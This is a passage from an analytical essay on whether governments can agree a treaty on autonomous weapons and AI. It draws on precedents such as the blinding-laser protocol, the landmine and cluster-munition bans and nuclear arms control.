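China has not opposed a treaty as directly. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as including weapons that nobody can stop after launch and that can learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little. China abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and again in October 2026 on the call to start negotiations.

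Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organization, predicted in C4ISRNET in 2023 that China would accept only non-binding agreements on its own terms. Georgetown University researchers cited by Hiebert say China's army has sought AI systems that can pilot combat vehicles and identify and strike targets. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control to slow the United States down. China's abstentions on autonomous weapons do not fit that theory well, though the theory is about AI in general.

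Israel has told the CCW that humanitarian law is sufficient and that autonomy could make attacks more precise. It also has a product to protect, the Harpy drone, which waits over an area and attacks radars without further approval from an operator.

Leading in a technology makes a government more likely to oppose limits on it, but does not determine how it votes. India voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was the right forum and that a binding instrument was premature. Yet India was not among the five states that voted against negotiations in October 2026. Neither were Britain and South Korea, which campaigners had listed in 2013 among the countries most advanced in developing these weapons. North Korea and Belarus voted against negotiations, though neither leads in the technology.

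### The military case against limits

Armed forces have practical reasons to want autonomous systems. The crew of a warship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so defensive guns such as the American Phalanx can fire without waiting for an operator. A remotely piloted drone may become useless when an enemy jams its radio link, but an autonomous one can finish its mission. Underwater vehicles have a similar problem because radio signals do not travel far through water. Autonomy can also keep soldiers out of danger and let one person direct many drones.

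The American argument that autonomy could protect civilians is plausible in some situations. A weapon that reliably recognizes a tank may do less damage than a barrage of unguided shells. But the same mistake could recur in every copy of the software, and test results are weak evidence of how a system will perform when an enemy is trying to fool it.

Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat in charge of disarmament and a leading supporter of binding rules, doubts that a treaty on autonomous weapons would require much military sacrifice (*Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). He argues that the two-tier approach would ban only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and that it is unclear what advantage an army would gain from a weapon it cannot control. Military officials have also had more than ten years to influence the proposed rules.

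This reply is strong for the September 2026 elements, which mostly repeat existing law, but weaker for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. An army fighting infantry under heavy jamming might find such weapons very useful, and a government that complied with the ban while its enemy did not could lose soldiers as a result.

Kmentt accepts that many governments fear rules their competitors might ignore, but he argues that waiting for everyone to join means tolerating weapons these governments consider unlawful. The argument that existing law suffices is similarly weak, because a law-abiding state would have to change very little to comply with a treaty that only restated the law. A government might still worry that courts or allies would interpret the new wording more strictly than the old.

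### When rivals accepted limits

The United States and the Soviet Union were more hostile to each other in the early 1960s than many rivals are today, but they still agreed to limit nuclear tests. They had spent six years discussing a ban on all tests, and they mainly disagreed about how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow and how inspectors would work. Underground tests were hard to detect reliably because small explosions could look like earthquakes on instruments. In 1963 the two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

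The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty needed no inspectors. Each superpower could quickly detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance and resume its own, so cheating was pointless. But the limit was modest, since both continued testing underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

The test ban also shows that leading states sometimes accept limits. France and China, whose nuclear programs were less advanced, refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere. The treaty inconvenienced them more than the superpowers. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of three reasons to negotiate, alongside disarmament and stability, and shows how the Nixon administration combined all three in the 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles.

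That treaty was part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which also froze the number of long-range missile launchers. A proposal for a similar freeze had failed in 1964, when the United States insisted on inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better reconnaissance satellites. *Dual Use Deception*, which Vaynman co-wrote, gives more credit to the Soviet Union's shift to underground missile silos, which looked nothing like the launch sites for its space rockets. Both changes happened at about the same time, so their effects are difficult to separate. According to Fearon, once monitoring was largely solved, the hardest part of the talks was deciding which weapons to count and how many each side could have.

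The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a harder test because it required inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of land-based missiles, many of them on mobile launchers that satellites could miss. Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Its negotiators later proposed intrusive inspections at only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. This arrangement is probably the closest precedent for checking how a data center uses its chips without seeing what it produces.

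The sensor only partly explains the Soviet change of position on inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. A government can therefore change its estimate of how much inspections would harm it even when the weapons stay the same.

Arms control treaties have failed even when they had good verification. Missile defense sites are easy to see, but the United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build more of them. The INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe have since collapsed, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. In 2023 Russia also suspended its participation in monitoring under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear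 weapons.

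## Are autonomous weapons and AI too hard to define and their harms too uncertain?

Negotiators have to agree on what a treaty covers, and campaigners usually need to point to victims to persuade governments to ban a weapon. People who doubt that a treaty on autonomous weapons is possible often argue that it would need a recognizable object and a visible injury. Landmines had both, but a drone looks the same whether or not a person chooses its targets, and its explosives cause the same wounds.

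This argument is too strong as a general rule. Governments banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967, before anyone had put one there, so an arms-control treaty does not always require victims. Visible injuries also do not always lead to a ban. Doctors have documented the burns from incendiary weapons for decades, but the CCW's parties have only restricted these weapons. The argument is more plausible for treaties that ban a weapon on humanitarian grounds, which is the kind most campaigners want for autonomous weapons.

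### Three campaigns compared

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful campaigns to ban blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. They chose these two because diplomats often cite them as precedents and because governments banned the lasers inside the CCW and the mines outside it.

They looked at three kinds of strategy in each campaign. Issue-related strategy is how campaigners describe a weapon and connect it to existing law. Actor-related strategy is how they recruit large organizations, pressure governments and build coalitions. Institution-related strategy is how they choose a forum, try to change its rules or leave it for another.

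| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Issue:** object | Lasers built to blind | A familiar device | A function that many weapons can have |
| **Issue:** injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | None that is characteristic |
| **Issue:** main legal argument | Unnecessary suffering | Harm to civilians and soldiers alike | Harm to civilians, which better software might reduce |
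| **Actors:** organizations | The Red Cross, later Human Rights Watch | More than 1,000 groups | 160 groups in 66 countries |
| **Actors:** leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada, Belgium and others | None; 30 CCW parties wanted a ban |
| **Institution** | CCW, by consensus | Separate talks that allowed a two-thirds vote | CCW, by consensus |

Rosert and Sauer found that the campaign against autonomous weapons raised awareness, provided expertise and built a coalition about as well as its predecessors had. They thought its main weakness was that it copied the earlier campaigns' arguments and sought the same kind of treaty, although autonomy is a different kind of problem.

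They proposed that campaigners ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a class of weapons. They also advised campaigners to rely less on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better software could make it untrue. They preferred the argument that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. Better software would not remove that objection, but a skeptical government could reply that landmines and artillery shells also kill people whom nobody chose individually.

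Rosert and Sauer say the comparison confirms that the factors they studied are needed, though it does not show which matter most. But both finished campaigns succeeded, so the comparison includes no failed campaign, whether one that lacked a clear object or injury or one that had both.

### Autonomy as a function

In an attack, a person or machine has to find a target, fix its position, track it, select it and engage it. Almost any weapon with sensors could select and engage targets by itself on some missions and not on others. Rosert and Sauer conclude that autonomous weapons are not a clearly definable category, which makes it hard to stigmatize them the way campaigners stigmatized mines.

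Some governments tried to narrow the subject by calling existing missile-defense guns "automatic" and reserving "autonomous" for more flexible machines. Sauer points out that engineers have no agreed boundary between the two. He thinks trying to define a class of weapons was a mistake from the start. The approach came from treaties that counted tanks or missiles, and some governments used the lack of a definition as an excuse to delay.

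The characterization that diplomats agreed on in September 2026 describes autonomous weapons by their function, but it leaves unclear which equipment counts as part of a weapon. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final version covers weapons and technology "operating together". Aurel Sari, writing on EJIL: Talk!, gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted under the earlier wording, but it might under the new one. In a network of sensors and launchers, the parts of the "weapon" could also change from one attack to the next. States might then have to legally review equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

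Autonomous weapons and AI are hard to define and their harms are uncertain. This makes a treaty harder to draft, but it does not explain why negotiations have not begun. The governments that blocked a mandate in November 2026 objected to new legal limits, and a better definition would not have removed that objection.

### How governments banned blinding lasers

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to a target. A beam that can disable an enemy's optical sensors can also destroy a retina, and by the mid-1970s American companies had contracts to develop laser weapons for helicopters. Government experts discussed using lasers against people at meetings in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) reports that the experts had little information and that some thought such weapons unlikely in the near future. Sweden raised the subject again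 during the CCW negotiations (Stop Killer Robots 2014), but states adopted the convention in 1980 without a rule on lasers.

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. The attempt failed. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that a few states with an interest in the weapons objected and that most others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden met the same indifference at the UN General Assembly that year and the next.

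The ICRC, where Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, then searched military journals and found signs that armies were developing such lasers. It held four expert meetings:

- In June 1989 specialists in lasers, eye medicine, psychology and law reviewed the problem and recommended further study.
- In mid-1990 a smaller group studied the technology and what it does to the eye.
- In November 1990 doctors compared blindness with other battle injuries.
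- In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries joined some of the earlier experts to discuss the law.

The doctors met because opponents of a ban argued that being blinded was better than being killed. Peters, who attended the later negotiations for Human Rights Watch, answers that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but blinded soldiers never do. At the last meeting, participants disagreed about whether existing law already banned blinding, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule and suggested adding a protocol to the CCW.

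In 1993, France requested the CCW's first Review Conference because of landmines, and the program had room for a new protocol only because Sweden kept pressing for it. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers and only the United States opposed it. The U.S. Army's lawyers had concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser did not cause unnecessary suffering.

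The American position changed within eight months. In the spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programs, which led to press coverage and a high-level review at the Defense Department. In July, 51 members of Congress asked the department to support a ban.

On 31 August the Army ordered 75 rifle-mounted lasers, including 25 low-powered versions for training. The Army had said that the weapon could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet away, according to Human Rights Watch. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Defense Department prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently and supported negotiations on them. On 5 October, while the Review Conference was meeting in Vienna, the department canceled the rifle program. The Army had planned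 to buy about 2,500 of the weapons.

The committee in Vienna set aside only four half-day sessions for lasers, and the conference adopted the blinding lasers protocol on 13 October 1995. It took effect on 30 July 1998, according to the ICRC announcement *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998).

### What the wording left out

The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The phrase came from Perry's announcement. France thought it meant lasers with no other function, and Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded delegates to include the broader American interpretation in the text, so the ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions.

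Many governments wanted to ban blinding itself as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain refused because a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war-crimes charges. The compromise requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people with other lasers.

The protocol also exempts blindness that is incidental to legitimate uses of lasers, including attacks on optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this exemption cannot cover a laser aimed at someone using binoculars, because the beam passes through the binoculars without damaging them and injures only the eyes.

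Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that this would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate, and the production ban was dropped.

Negotiators of the treaty on blinding laser weapons had trouble defining blindness. They chose a standard eye-chart score, although specialists told them that it suited cataracts better than laser injuries, which can destroy only part of a person's field of vision. Several delegations wanted a number so that they could tell whether someone had broken the rule. Governments accepted the flawed definition and adopted the treaty.

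### What the laser ban proves

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers as proof that governments can act early. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* says that states banned the lasers before their use became widespread, which is more accurate than the common claim that nobody had used them.

*Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier who saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker during the 1991 Gulf War and immediately lost his sight. The ICRC called him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. Britain had put lasers on warships in the early 1980s to dazzle pilots.

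The usual objection is that armies lost very little by giving up blinding lasers. Sauer calls them an "exotic niche capability", whereas autonomy could speed up reactions and keep weapons working when an enemy jams their radio links. Laser weapons needed a clear line of sight, and operators could not easily tell whether they had hit anyone. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for them.

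But that was not the Pentagon's view a year earlier. By one estimate that Peters cites, the United States had spent more than $400 million on these weapons by 1995. Perry found little support for them among senior officers only after campaigners and members of Congress forced the department to look at the question. Governments can therefore overestimate a weapon's value until someone makes them examine it, though a similar review is unlikely to find autonomy as a whole useless.

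The laser ban is a better precedent for a narrow rule. Perry's announcement called lasers "absolutely vital" for finding targets and guiding weapons, and the protocol did not restrict those uses. It banned one use that many officers disliked and did not need. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly allow missile defense and ban weapons that select people as targets. Sauer notes that the debate started over autonomous attacks on people, not on incoming missiles.

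### Defining a weapon by its purpose

Negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention faced a harder version of this problem. Chlorine purifies water and was also the first poison gas that armies used on a large scale in the First World War. Some inks contain thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard gas in one step. A ban on every chemical that could serve as a weapon would have shut down much of the chemical industry, and a fixed list would have left out any poison invented later.

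The convention therefore treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the types and quantities fit that purpose. A waterworks can keep chlorine, but a government that puts the same chlorine in a bomb breaks the treaty. Inspectors could treat chlorine attacks in Syria as violations even though Syria was allowed to own the gas.

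Purpose is hard to observe, so the convention adds three lists of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors can check. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group. The lists guide inspections, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not on them.

A duty of human control would resemble the purpose test because it would regulate how a military uses a weapon, not what the weapon is. According to Sauer, a frigate that fires automatically at incoming missiles for a short time on the open sea may still be under human control, but a tank gun in a city would need a person who understands the situation to approve every shell. The same software could be lawful in one place and unlawful in the other, just as the legality of chlorine depends on its purpose.

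The weak point of this approach is evidence. An inspector can ask why a country has more of a chemical than its factories need, but autonomy can't be measured as a quantity like this. The closest equivalents are the limits that the CCW drafts place on an autonomous weapon's operating time, area and number of attacks. If states put figures on these limits, an investigator could at least compare a weapon's settings with them.

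Control is also hard to judge once an enemy jams a drone's radio link. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that only decisions made before launch matter at that point, and that the September 2026 text may let operators escape responsibility for what follows. International criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander whose drone unforeseeably kills someone is unlikely to be prosecuted. Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes duties for states that use such weapons and liability for companies that make them.

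A purpose test would work less well for general-purpose AI models, because a developer usually cannot know what each user will do with one. Lawmakers have instead set thresholds based on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Developers can calculate the number of operations before they release a model, and lawmakers can set a threshold without agreeing on what "dangerous" means.

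But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. The EU lets officials change the threshold or designate a model below it. A treaty could allow similar changes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its lists of chemicals. In 2019 its parties added the Novichok nerve agents about twenty months after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England, which was quick for a treaty but would be slow for AI.

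A threshold could serve the same function as the chemical lists by identifying which developers must report their work and allow tests. It could not replace the purpose test, because it does not separate acceptable uses of a model from forbidden ones. Governments would still have to agree on which uses to forbid.

### Evidence of harm

Before the 1990s, most governments considered landmines lawful, useful and largely defensive. Rosert and Sauer describe how the ICRC, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights changed that view with data from field hospitals showing how many people mines injured and in how many countries. Campaigners added photographs of survivors and estimates of the cost of clearing fields and caring for amputees. Other studies found that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars.

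Campaigners against mines presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary", according to Rosert and Sauer. But the link between the weapon and the injury was rarely in doubt, because surgeons could often recognize a mine injury.

The ICRC had very few victims to cite in its case against blinding lasers, so it relied on forecasts from laser specialists and doctors. These were convincing because the injury was predictable and everyone could imagine being blind. The cover of its brochure for governments showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. A treaty can therefore be based on expected harm if people agree on what the harm will be.

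That is harder for autonomous weapons. ICRC surgeon Robin Coupland used records of more than 17,000 wounded patients to propose tests for whether a weapon causes excessive injury. Peters lists some of them, including whether a weapon inevitably disables people for life and whether it targets a particular part of the body. Blinding lasers meet both of these tests, but a drone with an ordinary explosive charge meets neither, whether a person or a machine chose the target. The objection to autonomous weapons is about how the target is chosen and how often that choice will be wrong, neither of which a hospital can record.

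The reports of autonomous attacks so far show the difficulty:

| Place and date | What reportedly happened | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | A UN panel reported that drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, "hunted down" retreating fighters | Whether the drones chose their own targets or killed anyone; the manufacturer said an operator must approve each attack |
| Near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about 2024 | Ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers | The drone maker is the source for the claim that AI identified the targets |
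| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, July 2026 | A Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians | Whether autonomous targeting caused the deaths |

Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the two Ukrainian cases as evidence that autonomous weapons are already killing people. The Zaporizhzhia case has the better physical evidence, since investigators examined the drone and found that it steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. But its operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks at a gas station, and it exploded near sheltering civilians after failing to clear a building that an older guided missile could also have hit.

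It is also unclear whether the drone would count as autonomous under the CCW chair's interpretation. It would if its operators chose only a type of target, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes, but perhaps not if they chose those particular tanks. To find out, investigators would need the drone's instructions as well as its wreckage, and the army that launched it has little reason to share the instructions.

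More cases will not necessarily solve this problem. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that where signals are jammed, nobody may be able to verify what a drone detected or targeted, even after it strikes. Campaigners could document many drone victims and still be unable to show how many of them a person had chosen to attack.

### Whether deployment helps the case for rules

By 2026, autonomous weapons were much harder to dismiss as science fiction. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites their use in Ukraine as a reason to start negotiations immediately. Something similar happened with lasers. Doswald-Beck at first found the Chinese and American laser products of 1995 discouraging, but they turned out to help because officials could no longer believe that such weapons were far off.

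The difference is that the American Army had ordered only 75 of its lasers and did not depend on them. Russia and Ukraine use drones every day in places where jamming can make remote control impossible. A government gives up more by banning a weapon its soldiers already rely on than by banning a prototype, and the companies and military units that work with the weapon will argue for keeping it. The ICRC, which wants a treaty, also warns that the risks will be much harder to contain once autonomous weapons are in wide use.

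Weapons can still be banned after they are deployed. Most countries gave up landmines that their armies already had, although the United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty banning them. Autonomous weapons may be dividing states in a similar way. In 2026, more states became ready to negotiate on these weapons, while the United States and Russia remained opposed. It is hard to say how much the fighting in Ukraine contributed to the increase.

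Wider use of autonomous weapons probably strengthens the case for some rule while making a broad ban less likely. On 3 December 2026, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* called on governments to reconsider a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would be narrow, like the one on blinding lasers, and would let navies keep their automatic missile defenses. But if the account of the attack near Bakhmut is correct, at least one army has already tried a weapon of this kind in combat and found that it worked.

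## Can willing states make a treaty without the leading powers?

Governments that want a treaty can write one without the leading military powers. They did so for landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017, each time after a consensus forum had failed to act. Moving an issue from a blocked body to another with different members or voting rules is called a change of forum. None of the three treaties binds the United States, Russia or China, so their value depends on what they change among the states that join and how much they influence the others.

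### How landmines left the CCW

The CCW's first Review Conference ended in May 1996 with an amended protocol on landmines. It required mines to be detectable and some to disable themselves after a time, but it did not ban landmines. UN agencies, the ICRC and a large coalition of campaigners had wanted a total ban. Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, later said that consensus had left the talks "held hostage to the position of the most recalcitrant members".

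Canada invited governments that favored a ban to Ottawa that October, and about 75 came. At the close of the meeting, Axworthy challenged them to return within 14 months, by the end of 1997, to sign a finished treaty. No international body had given them a mandate to negotiate one.

The organizers also controlled who could negotiate. According to Human Rights Watch, which belonged to the campaign, a government could take full part in the Ottawa meeting only if it endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban. To negotiate the final text, it had to sign a second declaration, issued in Brussels in June 1997, and so commit to finishing the treaty that year. Other governments could attend as observers, so those that doubted the need for a landmine treaty had no vote on its text. The CCW's parties, by contrast, have spent thirteen years arguing over whether autonomous weapons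 need a treaty at all.

The negotiators met in Oslo on 1 September, after preparatory meetings in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels. A two-thirds majority could change the draft over the objections of the rest. The negotiators never used this power, but it weakened the position of the United States, which had joined the talks late. American diplomats wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, a looser definition and a delay in the treaty's entry into force. They could have withheld consensus in the CCW until they got these changes, but in Oslo they needed allies. They did not find enough, and the United States did not sign the treaty.

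The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 121 states signed it in Ottawa in December. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, though they can ask for more time to finish clearance.

### Cluster munitions and the nuclear ban

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. Israel had used them heavily in Lebanon in the summer of 2006, but that November several CCW parties still opposed negotiating a protocol. On the last day of the Review Conference, Norway announced its own talks. Forty-six states endorsed the goal in Oslo in February 2007. After further conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

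Norway and six partners also kept control of the draft and worked suggestions into it after each conference, instead of using the bracketed drafts usual in UN talks. Rosert and Sauer also credit the regional conferences in both the landmine and cluster talks, where officials could learn about the subject before having to negotiate.

Human Rights Watch reports that more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions, as did two thirds of the producers and users. The United States stayed away, but several of its allies wanted their soldiers to be able to keep fighting beside Americans who used the weapon, and Article 21 of the convention allows this. A leading power can therefore influence a treaty it boycotts if its allies want to join.

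No country with nuclear weapons took part in negotiating the treaty that bans them. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment, and 127 states backed a pledge to work toward prohibiting the weapons. When the 2015 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, supporters turned to the UN General Assembly, which voted in 2016 to call a negotiating conference. The conference adopted the treaty the next year after two sessions. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and under a consensus rule that one vote would have blocked the treaty.

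According to Human Rights Watch, the three processes took between seven and fifteen months from launch to adoption. They were fast partly because the strongest opponents were absent. Delegates who have already agreed to ban a weapon have less to argue about, especially if their own countries do not have it.

### Taking a blocked text to the General Assembly

Supporters of the nuclear test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty moved to a different forum much later in the process. They negotiated by consensus with the major powers present, and left only when a few states blocked a finished text.

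India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996. Australia then put the same text before the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Israel, Iran and Egypt have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

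The test ban has had some effect anyway. Its international monitoring network is already working, and from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test explosion. But the United States and Russia had stopped testing several years before the vote, so the treaty explains only part of this restraint.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which forbids arms exports that a government knows would be used for atrocities, needed ratification by any 50 states to enter into force. It did so in December 2014, less than two years after the UN General Assembly adopted it, without China, Russia or the United States as parties. China joined in 2020. The United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, and Russia never signed.

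| Treaty | Forum that failed to act | Where states adopted the treaty | Final vote | Ratifications needed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | CCW, 1996 | Independent conference in Oslo, 1997 | No vote | Any 40 | 1999 |
| Cluster munitions | CCW, 2006 | Independent conference in Dublin, 2008 | No vote | Any 30 | 2010 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Non-Proliferation Treaty review, 2015 | UN conference in New York, 2017 | 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | Any 50 | 2021 |
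| Nuclear test ban | Conference on Disarmament, 1996 | General Assembly, 1996 | 158 to 3, with 5 abstentions | 44 named states | No |
| Arms trade | UN conference, 2013 | General Assembly, 2013 | 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | Any 50 | 2014 |

Supporters can escape a veto by changing forum, but the treaty's own rules on entry into force may create another. They also need a complete text to put to a vote. In November 2026 the CCW's parties had only a set of elements for autonomous weapons, so supporters had no complete treaty text to take to the UN General Assembly.

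### What the treaties have changed

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have had clear effects on the countries that joined them.

| | States that joined | States that stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| **Landmines:** stocks | 94 states have destroyed more than 55 million mines | Fewer than 50 million mines, by campaigners' estimate, more than half of them Russian |
| **Landmines:** use | A few reported or alleged cases | Extensive use by Russia in Ukraine and by Myanmar's army |
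| **Landmines:** production and trade | Prohibited | About a dozen possible producers; almost no acknowledged exports from the mid-1990s until 2024 |
| **Cluster munitions:** stocks | 99 percent of declared stocks destroyed by 2022 | 47 countries held stocks in 2022 |
| **Cluster munitions:** use | None reported by 2022 | Use by both Russia and Ukraine since 2022 |
| **Cluster munitions:** production and trade | Prohibited | The United States has supplied Ukraine since 2023 |

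Some benefits of a treaty do not depend on what other countries do. Thirty-two parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have finished clearing their mined land, according to *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Mozambique, once one of the most heavily mined countries in the world, declared itself clear in 2015. Clearance made its farmers safer even though Russia and China had not joined.

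The treaties' effect on countries that stayed out is harder to show. Carpenter argues in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* that they "dramatically altered even the behavior of nonsignatories". Production data partly support this. About 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and around 40 have stopped, including Egypt and Israel, which never joined the mine ban treaty. Human Rights Watch also says that many countries outside the cluster munitions treaty were phasing out those weapons by 2022.

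The evidence on trade is weaker. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty banning them, so the treaty did not cause that decision. It also did not stop the United States from agreeing in November 2024 to send some to Ukraine.

The nuclear ban has had the least visible effect, since no nuclear-armed state has joined. Carpenter suggests it may have contributed to the January 2022 declaration by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". But Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, and Russia was hinting at using nuclear weapons within two months of the 2022 declaration.

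Countries that were ready to give up a weapon were the most likely to join, so comparing parties with non-parties exaggerates what the treaties achieved. Better evidence comes from governments that changed their minds during the talks. Britain, for example, went to Dublin hoping to keep some of its cluster munitions, but in the last days of the conference it agreed to give them all up.

### The withdrawals since 2025

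Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

All five countries border Russia, which never joined either treaty. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend themselves. Finland made a similar argument two weeks later.

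Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty, but under Article 20 a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School calls the step unlawful.

These withdrawals support the main objection to treaties without the leading powers: a government that gives up a weapon its enemy keeps may regret it when the threat grows. But the five states made up only about 3 percent of the landmine treaty's members. Norway, which also borders Russia, has remained in both treaties, which suggests that bordering a non-party does not make withdrawal inevitable.

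The landmine and cluster munitions treaties also lack permanent inspectorates, so they rely heavily on campaigners to document violations. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School reports that global funding for humanitarian groups fell by more than 30 percent between 2024 and 2025, and its interviewees said they had cut back on research and travel.

### Why autonomous weapons stayed in Geneva

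The CCW's 2021 Review Conference refused to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. Carpenter was not discouraged, because campaigners had mainly used the CCW to recruit sympathetic governments. She expected those governments to leave the forum, as they had over landmines and cluster munitions after a single failed conference. According to World Politics Review, she concluded that they would not wait another five years to discuss a treaty and would next do so outside Geneva.

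The expert group met again in Geneva in March 2022. Russia's delegates could not travel, ostensibly because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, so Russia refused to adopt the agenda. The group spent two of its five days on procedure and the other three in closed informal sessions, but supporters of a treaty still did not leave the group.

The supporters also met elsewhere. Kmentt lists regional conferences in Costa Rica, the Philippines, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone. Austria hosted a large international conference in Vienna in April 2024, and the General Assembly held consultations in New York in May 2025. But none of these meetings had a mandate to write a treaty. In November 2026, almost five years after Carpenter's prediction, the supporters were back in Geneva asking the CCW for negotiations. She was right that they would look for other places to talk, but they did not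 move the treaty talks out of the CCW.

One reason is that many supporters want the main military powers to take part. Kmentt, who has led Austria's work on the issue, wrote in early 2025 that some Western governments were frustrated with the CCW but wary of a treaty that excluded major powers and might not suit their own military interests. Supporters therefore did not yet have "a sufficient partnership" to take the discussions elsewhere. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

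Human Rights Watch, which in 2022 urged governments to negotiate outside the CCW, found that some also feared for their reputation. After years of asking the CCW to act, leaving just as it received new proposals might look like bad faith. Others thought a treaty made outside the UN would carry less authority. Human Rights Watch replied that the landmine treaty had 164 parties, compared with the CCW's 126 at the time, and that the UN Secretary-General performs official functions for it. States could also pursue both tracks, since the 2019 principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", not the only one.

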